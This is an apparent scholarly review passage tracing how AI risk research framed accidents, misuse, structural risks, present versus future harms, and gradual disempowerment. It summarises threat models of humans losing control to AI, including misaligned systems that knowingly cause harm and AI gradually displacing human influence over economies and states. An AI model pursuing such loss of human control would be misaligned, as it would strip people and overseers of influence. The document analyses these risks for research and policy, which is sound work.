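In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) connected these categories to three perspectives on advanced AI. In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few agents are far more capable than people, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined. In the ecology perspective, there is a variety of systems, services and AI-run organizations. Dafoe's examples were Hanson's ems and Drexler's services. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and even ordinary systems can change wages, surveillance, market power and the military balance.

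Many people who took the first perspective also thought about risk in terms of accidents and misuse. The other two perspectives make structural risks easier to see. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, but it is hard to name one person or group whose better behaviour would have averted them.

The perspectives also lead to different priorities. The more someone expects a single machine to gain a decisive strategic advantage soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it, and on their culture, safety expertise and infrastructure. Someone who expects an ecology of systems or a general-purpose technology has more reason to focus on existing social systems and to work with social scientists and policymakers, because both the risk and the chances to reduce it would be spread more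 widely.

The wider view can be hard to argue for, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If 9 of those 10 points depend on one leading laboratory, a project that halves the risk there removes 4.5 points. If the 10 points are spread evenly over 20 pathways, a project that halves the risk from one pathway removes only a quarter of a point. Structural work looks better if it removes a factor that contributes to many pathways. Removing a factor that accounts for a tenth of the risk in all 20 would remove a full point, four times as much as halving the risk from a single pathway. Dafoe made this argument with an analogy to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy.

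Competition is one such factor. If intense rivalry makes developers sacrifice safety for performance, it can also make them sacrifice anything else that reduces performance, such as privacy or relative equality. Dafoe called this value erosion.

He thought that people worried about existential risk often put the superintelligence perspective first because it describes new and concrete ways for humans to lose all power, with causes close to the harm. He asked them to keep it but consider a broader range of perspectives. He conceded that this makes it harder to set priorities, because anyone who gives some weight to most areas of social science has many more questions to choose from.

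### A category or a way of looking

The term "structural risk" also caused confusion. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, noted that people used it for different ideas. They argued that it is primarily a perspective from which one can look for the structural causes of any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, one can ask how important incentives are as a cause of a given risk, or how much changing them would help, but it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural.

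They still thought it was worth separating AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from dangers that would exist without AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Clarke later wrote in the comments that even this distinction mostly added confusing abstraction. He wanted to keep the point that things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three.

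David Krueger, who had worked with Critch on the problems of delegating to AI, called the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, like climate change, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless governments regulated them, as with any technology whose harms fall largely on others. In his view, "accident" makes a danger sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but he thought almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He asked others to stop using the distinction without caveats.

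Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that calling a product's failure an "accident" implies that someone is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounds much more as if no specific person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would then conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook their incentives to be less cautious.

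Shah's objection matters for anyone who wants to hold companies responsible, but it concerns only a connotation, since explaining harm by incentives doesn't have to excuse anyone. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed the legal degrees of fault, from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accident. Turning off the brake might well count as reckless, and a law that punished it would also change every competitor's incentives.

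Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended a narrower distinction. He found it useful to ask whether the people who switched on a system that kills everyone wanted this to happen, because newcomers often assume they did. But he agreed that some risks are neither accidents nor misuse. In his example, two countries at war each have an AI that tries to win as its generals ask, and the fighting wipes out humanity.

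A more damaging criticism is that "structural" is a catch-all. If every risk has structural causes, the word can't help anyone choose between projects. Lists of structural risks range from nuclear crises to lonely people who prefer an AI companion to their friends, which have little in common except that no single actor is clearly to blame. But "public health" is just as broad, and it became a useful label once researchers had methods and data for particular problems within it.

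### Measuring slopes

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tried to supply methods for studying structural risks. The paper distinguished cases in which existing structures cause AI risks, cases in which AI changes structures, and feedback loops in which each worsens the other. In one such loop, American distrust of China's military use of civilian research led to restrictions on chip exports. The restrictions sped up China's own chip production, which kept the race between the two countries going.

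For each case, Kilian looked for changes in trust, power and incentives, from the level of individuals and companies up to the whole world. The paper then proposed an index with four dimensions:

- how fast AI improves and spreads
- how far businesses and armed forces have integrated it
- whether companies and governments adopt and follow sensible policies
- how much people and organizations depend on it

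Analysts would convert statistics, press reports and expert judgements to a common scale and add them up. The scores could set the starting conditions for thousands of simulations in which companies, states and criminals follow simple rules. Officials could then play through the most worrying scenarios as wargames.

Kilian admitted that measuring structural risk is difficult and imprecise, and the paper proposed an index without calculating it for any country. A total score can also mislead, because a country that scores 9 for dependence and 1 for weak policy gets the same total as one that scores 5 for both, though the two probably need different help. Kilian modelled the index on political risk indices, which can be compared with later coups and defaults. It is less clear what events would show that a structural risk index was right.

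Work on narrower questions may be easier to check. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) examined people who rely on AI to reason about uncertain questions. He pointed out that researchers study the dangers of overreliance more than how it develops.

Other research draws on the study of industrial disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger as an accident caused by a seal. In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan had explained it differently. NASA had gradually come to accept seal damage because shuttles kept returning safely despite it, a process she called the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies this to AI companies and argues that an organization can complete every evaluation and red-teaming exercise and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens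 within those procedures. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that the best defence is to design hazards out of a system, and that AI research pays too little attention to this. Both 2026 papers bring in the kind of expertise Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked for seven years earlier.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published its plan for making artificial general intelligence safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divided the dangers into four areas:

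- **Misuse:** a user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realizing it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

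Misalignment and mistakes together roughly cover what Amodei and colleagues had called accidents. The fourth area, structural risk, follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Dafoe had moved to Google DeepMind and was one of the plan's 30 authors. The plan's examples include a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, surveillance that keeps dictatorships stable, and AI-made information that leaves people unsure what to trust.

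The plan by Shah and colleagues covers only misuse and misalignment. They left out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them. They left out structural risks because the area is much larger than the others and each risk in it often needs its own approach. They also argued that many of the solutions require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create, that what counts as a solution may be a political question for many groups to discuss, and that some of the risks may not be severe enough for a plan about severe harm.

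The point about institutions is strong. Few people would want an AI company to decide alone how a country should share its wealth or run its elections. A technical plan also needs limits, and the paper states its limits openly.

Some of the other reasons for leaving out structural risks are weaker. Misuse also includes separate problems, such as biological weapons, hacking and persuasion, and the plan discusses each. A developer's own choices also help create the competitive pressure. Shah and colleagues partly accepted this, since they hoped their paper would help build agreement on standards and so prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

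They also described structural risks as slow enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. But elsewhere they considered it plausible that AI will speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to react to anything. Even a danger that builds up over years, as the one from railway timetables did, can turn into a catastrophe within days.

The definitions also leave a gap. If the leaders of an AI company used its systems to seize power, the harm would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because the developer would intend it. It would not be structural either if a change in one leader's behaviour could have prevented it. Shah and colleagues note that their four areas are not exhaustive.

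They added that much of their technical work would help with structural risks anyway. If developers can train a model to meet any target, a government can require models to meet even a vague standard, such as not misleading users. This holds where the harm comes from how a model behaves. A regulator worried about AI companions, for instance, could set rules that developers would be able to follow. The technical work helps much less with the missile submarines, where the danger comes from the system doing its job well. Rival states need an agreement in that case, and a way to check each other's compliance. Better alignment could even increase some structural risks, because people will delegate more to systems that reliably obey.

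### Later frameworks and the international report

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that builds up over a decade through thousands of separate decisions would rarely meet all five criteria, however it was classified. The categories OpenAI tracked were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

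*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's safety framework that lists the erosion of democratic values and unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The graders gave it 10 per cent for justifying its exclusions, because the company had not explained why it left out loss of control and automated AI research. *Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risk, counts cognitive decline, disruption of the labour market and digital addiction among "the most existential threats posed by AI", but sets them aside as "ill-defined" and impossible to solve by technical work alone.

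The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, covers more of the structural risks. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. It discusses two systemic risks, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, in about 12 of its roughly 50 pages on risks. The 2025 edition also covered privacy, the environment and market concentration, but after consultation Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

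"Systemic" in this sense refers to how widely people use AI, while "structural" refers to whether incentives drive the harm. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" in yet another sense. Bengio and colleagues did discuss competitive pressure to put speed before safety, but they treated it as an obstacle to managing risks, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had treated it as a source of risk.

### What a third word changed

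The evidence that the distinction between accident and misuse came before the research is weak. Researchers were already studying unreliable and misaligned systems before 2016, and the distinction became standard after each side had its own agenda, so the research seems to have shaped the distinction at least as much as the reverse.

The second sign that framing shaped research is the reasons given for leaving risks out, and here the evidence is mixed. Brundage and colleagues defined their subject by bad intent, which excluded threats from people who mean no harm. Google DeepMind listed structural risks but left them out of its plan, citing tractability and responsibility. The third sign, a concentration of work on accident and misuse, is clear in that plan, which is almost entirely about misuse and misalignment.

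The fourth sign, neglect of a known risk, is also clear, but mostly within AI safety. In 2024 Kilian still found limited research on structural risks, with exceptions such as nuclear deterrence. Economists and military strategists had long studied parts of the problem without calling it "structural risk", so some of the neglect was a division of labour between fields.

This case also comes close to testing how much a change in vocabulary can affect research. After 2019 the field had a term for the missing risks, "structural risks", and it spread. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as a matter of course, and a widely used introductory course on AI safety assigned Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. If the lack of a term had been the main obstacle, a good deal of research should have followed. By 2025 there was some, but a leading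 laboratory used the term mainly to identify risks its own plan did not cover. The test is imperfect because funding and AI itself also changed in those years, and new fields can take more than a decade to grow.

Dafoe's involvement is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the framing explanation. He helped write both the 2018 report and the 2025 plan, though he was not a core contributor to the plan, and between the two he made the best-known case for studying structural risks. He is very unlikely to have overlooked them in 2025. A better explanation for their exclusion from the plan is the limits of what one company's technical staff can do.

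## Present harms or future catastrophe

Most people who argued over accidents, misuse and structure already worried about advanced AI. A largely separate group of researchers studied harms that AI was already causing. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify gender from photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program used medical costs as a measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

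An alignment researcher would say the hospital program had the wrong objective, like the cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, while Obermeyer's team called the problem racial bias. The people who used these two vocabularies also met in different places and had different funders. Researchers who studied bias and surveillance had a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which began in 2018, and the AI Now Institute in New York, whose first report had "near-term" in its title. When Gebru founded an institute in 2021, its funders included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. People who studied catastrophe met on LessWrong and at places like FHI, and relied heavily on Open Philanthropy for funding.

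Relations between people focused on present harms and those focused on future catastrophe were often poor. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", as Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Some on the other side thought catastrophe mattered far more than any present problem. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists".

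In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons for the split. First, debates about catastrophe developed around AI agents that learn by trial and reward, while research on social harms covered many other kinds of system. Second, prominent writers on catastrophe often subscribed to effective altruism or longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations, and some researchers on present harms found these views objectionable or irrelevant.

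### Four distinctions under two labels

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the divide a mistake. It argued that today's policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on present problems could use the forecasting done by researchers who study long-term risks.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) went further and questioned the labels. It found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different distinctions, sometimes switching between them in a single definition. For example, one guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. The table lists the four distinctions, with a research project for each.

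| Distinction | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end | A project and its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Existing AI | Much more advanced AI | Soares and colleagues' work on corrigibility: long-term end, since it concerns agents that nobody had built |
| **Impacts** | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future | A study of how data collection changes norms of privacy over decades: long-term end, although the systems already exist |
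| **Certainty** | Well-understood problems | Speculative ones | Buolamwini and Gebru's test: near-term end, since they measured the errors |
| **Extremity** | Harms of any size | Only very large harms | Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance: long-term end, since it states a focus on extreme risks |

All four distinctions are matters of degree, and a project can be near-term on one and long-term on another. A policing program that sends patrols to the same districts year after year uses existing AI, but the resulting inequality could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone judged that AI Now worked on the immediate effects of current systems, while the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, worked mostly on the long-term effects of both current and advanced systems.

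The labels also led people to answer arguments that nobody had made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not close and so not a threat. Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. The real disagreement was over whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, had expressed that doubt more directly when he compared worrying about the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

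Some forecasters now expect advanced AI in 2027, so "long-term" no longer describes it well. Present harms may also last for decades, since a government's database of faces could easily still be in use in 2060.

### The years in between

Researchers who sort problems into near and long term may overlook the period between. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, defined near-term AI as systems that exist or that developers have a clear path to building, long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as what falls between them. Baum knew of only two earlier studies devoted to medium-term AI, both by the legal scholar Edward Parson and colleagues. One, *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), describes a period in which AI transforms societies while remaining mostly under human control, and finds that it "receives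 much less attention" than the near or long term.

Baum proposed that the medium term should matter to both factions. Presentists would find it close enough to study, and futurists would care because it shapes the AI that follows. He also described the opposite possibility, that the medium term is a "dead zone" too uncertain for presentists and too minor for futurists.

Baum looked for common ground in four areas: governing institutions, cooperation between developers, corporate incentives and the armed forces. Institutions can last for decades, so a body that governments create to deal with privacy might one day have to deal with superhuman AI. The UN Security Council, for example, still has the permanent members it had after the Second World War. Military systems also last, and in 2016 some American nuclear weapon systems still used floppy disks from the 1970s. On corporate incentives,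 Baum warned that regulation would become harder if research towards general AI earned profits along the way, which has since happened with chatbots.

He concluded that there was some support for common ground, though some areas remained unclear. He did not ask presentists or futurists what they thought, and he based his claim of neglect on his own reading of the literature.

Parson's group had a simpler explanation than the labels: researchers' disciplines and methods led them to study either present harms or future catastrophe. A statistician can measure the errors of an existing program, and a philosopher can reason about an ideal agent. Neither method is much use for predicting how people and AI will run offices together in ten years.

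AI's effect on work fell between present harms and future catastrophe. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) criticised the field of AI safety for putting relatively little emphasis on medium- and long-term effects on society. They cited a study that found a 21 per cent drop in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared. Labour economists had studied automation for decades, so the neglect was mainly within AI safety.

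### Collapse by accumulation

Kasirzadeh tried to join the two sides by asking whether present harms could add up to a catastrophe. What she calls the decisive hypothesis holds that existential risk from AI comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis holds that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

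She illustrates accumulation with a "perfect storm" set in 2040:

1. Personalized propaganda and fabricated videos spread until rational public debate is nearly impossible.
2. Criminals take over household devices and assemble them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Democracies adopt surveillance methods that people once associated with dictatorships. Citizens censor themselves and lose trust in their institutions.
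4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. Constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling wear away privacy, free expression and equal treatment.
6. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
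7. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer know what to believe, which makes it harder to restore order. Failures of AI systems spread to hospitals and communications.
8. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may collapse irreversibly.

The first five steps develop side by side over years, and each makes the later ones worse. A cyberattack on a society with functioning markets and trusted officials would disrupt it for a week or a month.

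Kasirzadeh argues least for step 8, the step that needs the most support. She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but it gives little reason to think the collapse would be permanent, since those economies recovered.

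How much harm accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI does 3 points of damage a year to a society's resilience, on a scale of 100, and that people repair a tenth of the damage each year. The damage levels off at 30 points, where yearly repair equals new damage. If people repair only a twentieth, it levels off at 60, and if they repair 3 per cent, it climbs towards 100. So the same yearly harm can leave a society damaged but stable, or ruin it. The dangerous harms are those that also slow repair, for example by discrediting courts, elections and the press. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes such harms, but nobody knows the rates of damage and repair, and she calls for simulations to study them.

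A lasting dictatorship is another way for the damage to become permanent. If AI surveillance made a regime impossible to overthrow, humanity would have lost its future even if everyone survived. The usual broad definition counts this as existential. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve the term for extinction. By their definition, lost jobs and lost trust are not enough, and the scenario is existential only if its wars or pathogens cause extinction. It then ends much like a decisive catastrophe but builds up over a longer time.

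Experts expect such harms to be serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a multi-round survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks in late 2025. Even with pragmatic precautions, they put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10 per cent for inequality and unemployment, and also for centralized power. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost over $100 billion, which is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and a society can recover from losses many times that size.

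### Present AI as a risk factor

Present harms can matter for existential risk without causing a collapse themselves. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the term "existential risk factor" from Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI. It means a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it might push states to build or use more dangerous weapons.

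Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced how existing AI could contribute to existential risk by changing who has power over whom and how people get information. If American officials believe that China is winning an AI race, that belief can discourage cooperation and safety precautions even if it is false. Large technology companies can also resist governments. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

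This claim is more modest than Kasirzadeh's and easier to defend, but the effects may be small. Suppose that AI-made disinformation raised the chance of a great-power war this century by 5 percentage points, and that such a war raised the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2 points. The disinformation would then add 0.1 points to the risk of existential catastrophe. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI over the same period at one in ten, a hundred times as much. A factor that worsens several dangers would count for more, which is the argument Dafoe made for work on structural causes.

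### Does talk of catastrophe distract?

Crawford's complaint became much more common in 2023, after the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people should care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

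Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by attracting investment to AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, and directing companies' public statements and politicians' proposals towards the future. They doubted that such talk causes these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. They added that more investment could also pay for work on present problems. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

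In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second instead rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third gave all three ratings. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group's.

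| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

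The significance levels are adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In that study, whatever they had read, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

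*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer concerned about catastrophe, overstates the result in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A respondent can rate every risk 9 out of 10, but a researcher who spends a three-year grant on deceptive AI can't also spend it on hospital software. Five headlines also influence people much less than ten years among colleagues who all consider one problem the most important. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing that would require following grants and careers over time to see, for instance, whether foundations cut their support for research on discrimination as money for work on catastrophe grew.

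### Two reviews of the literature

For *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil searched two large databases of academic papers in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that treated the subject only in passing. At least two of them read each of the remaining 81 papers.

Almost none of the 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed discussed the conditions that dangerous AI would depend on, such as chips, investment and politics. Most treated AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities keep growing. Few drew on the humanities or social sciences. One that did, by Leggett, compared uncontrollable AI to a market economy that already manipulates people better than any person could.

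The search terms explain part of this. They included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which a political scientist who studies surveillance would have little reason to use. Bareis and colleagues also counted only peer-reviewed work, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They openly criticize the debate and want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcomes to the way AI is embedded in society.

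In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed research on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as making them withstand attacks and interpreting what they do. They warned that treating safety as a matter of existential risk could put off people who do this work for other reasons. Their findings differ from those of the other review, but the two are compatible because one team searched for papers about catastrophe and the other for papers about safety. Neither review measures how much effort goes to each kind of risk, which would take a broader count like the one researchers at MIT have attempted.

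### The case for specialising

People who focus on catastrophe can accept that the labels are muddled and still defend their choice on the grounds that the stakes are high and the problem has been neglected. If a project lowered the chance of human extinction from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would save 40 million of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, even without counting future generations. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason in 2016, saying that, other things being equal, it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people more deeply. For years hardly anyone worked on the problem, so one more researcher could make a large difference.

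The weak point is the 1 per cent, which nobody can measure. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures make guesses look precise. But refusing to give a figure doesn't make the risk zero, and a funder still has to decide how much to spend on it.

Neglect is a less stable reason to study a risk than the stakes are. It was a strong reason in 2010, but it weakens as a field grows, and it is now arguably a better reason to study accumulative risks and the medium term than the better-known scenarios. Researchers who specialise in one kind of risk can also miss useful methods from work on another. Kasirzadeh points out that techniques for interpreting AI models were first developed with social risks in mind and led to work that people now pursue to prevent catastrophe.

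### What the labels can explain

The labels "presentist" and "futurist" probably did not cause the split in AI risk research. Bostrom wrote about existential risk in 2002, and others were studying biased software before anyone used these terms. The labels mostly described two groups that already existed, though they may have helped to keep them apart.

Researchers and funders gave reasons that fit the division between near-term and long-term risks. But Open Philanthropy and Dafoe's agenda cited the size of the harm, and Ng cited uncertainty. Neither is about time, so these reasons support Prunkl and Whittlestone's four distinctions better than the simple division.

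There is reasonable evidence that research concentrated on present harms and future catastrophe and neglected the effects of AI over the next ten or twenty years, although that evidence comes from experts' impressions and from searches that favoured one of the two topics. Research methods explain much of this pattern. The neglected effects are too uncertain to measure, as researchers of present harms require, and often too mild to rank among the worst dangers, which researchers of catastrophe prioritise.

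Prunkl and Whittlestone both wrote that they worked mainly on the medium- and long-term effects of existing or slightly more advanced AI, primarily because others had neglected these effects. In their case, noticing that the two labels left out this topic was a reason to study it.

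## Gradual disempowerment, described early and studied late

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power. The term and the first full-length study of the idea date from 2025, but philosophers and bloggers had been describing versions of it for more than twenty years.

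### Bostrom's whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach a much more advanced stage. In a "shriek", they reach it in a narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization arises and then slowly and permanently loses nearly everything people value.

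Bostrom named ten bangs, including nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence, but only two whimpers. One was conquest by aliens, which he left to future generations. In the other, evolution among advanced minds removes the activities people value because those activities don't help anyone compete. He called this a weighty concern for long-term strategy, since early choices might start a process that nobody could later stop. In an appendix, he suggested that the only way to prevent it might be to favour minds that keep such activities, for example by taxing those that don't. He suggested that this would require a singleton, a single highest authority.

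The neglect of the whimper in 2002 is weak evidence about the effect of framing, because scholars were neglecting existential risk as a whole. Bostrom complained that they had written more about the dung fly. He also warned of a "good-story bias", a tendency to overrate dangers that would make a good film. His example of a dull danger was sudden extinction without a struggle, but a slow loss of influence would make an even duller film.

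In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) developed the evolutionary whimper into two scenarios. Both assume that people can copy their minds into computers. In the first, copied minds start outsourcing arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives to specialized modules. Minds that do everything themselves are less efficient and lose out, until perhaps no conscious mind is left. In the second, minds stay conscious, but competition leaves them time only for drudgery.

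Bostrom distinguished two ways of losing such a competition. The losers may run out of resources and die, or survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who keep their hobbies own 99 per cent of all wealth and increase it by 2 per cent a year, while single-minded competitors own 1 per cent and increase it by 4 per cent. The competitors catch up after about 240 years, by which time the hobbyists are more than 100 times as rich as when they started. Bostrom counted even this second kind of loss as a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have served better purposes.

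He also developed his earlier remedy into a tax on outsourcing and subsidies for minds that keep their hobbies. If only one country adopted these policies, it would fall behind the others, so he concluded that only a singleton could control evolution.

Bostrom hoped to prompt more rigorous work, but his paper gave other researchers little to start from. Nobody could copy a mind, there was nothing to measure, and the only remedy he proposed was a new world order. Eight years later, Sotala was still retelling the outsourcing scenario in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), adding that AI systems with no respect for human life might outcompete the ones that protect people.

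*Superintelligence* returned to the idea in 2014. Bostrom imagined a society of economic marvels in which nobody is conscious, and called it a "Disneyland with no children". The image appears in the book's discussion of multipolar outcomes. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on that part of the book, suggested ideas for further investigation.

### Moloch and the gardener

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander was among the book's first readers. *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, argues that fierce competition between minds that can edit themselves will eliminate love, family and art, because none of these maximizes productivity. The post then speculates about new life forms inside such an economy, speculation he labelled "total crackpottery". He also thought a singleton was more likely than this outcome.

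Seventeen days later, Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, generalized the point. In one of his examples, rats live comfortably on an island and make art until their numbers outgrow the food supply. Rats that give up art to look for food then survive slightly more often, and after some generations no rat makes art. Every rat may regret this, but any rat that returned to art would be less likely to survive. Alexander named the force behind all such traps Moloch, after a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

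Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replied that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness could win if behaviour were only 95 per cent selfish. That may be true where competition leaves some slack, but a starving rat can't be even 5 per cent unselfish and survive.

In *Moloch*, a writer at the Future of Humanity Institute urged everyone to read the essay and said the institute "may try to do some research" on the idea.

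Alexander's remedy was a "Gardener", a powerful entity that promotes human values and keeps competition in check. Like Bostrom's singleton, it would put one power above all competitors. A reader convinced by either writer had good reason to work on aligning a superintelligence, but little reason to study how a parliament or a labour market loses influence over events. These early descriptions may have sent people towards research that was already popular.

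### The argument of 2025

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, started from existing institutions instead of copied minds. They credited Bostrom, Alexander and Critch with earlier versions of the idea. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
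3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Power in one system helps to gain power in the others.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

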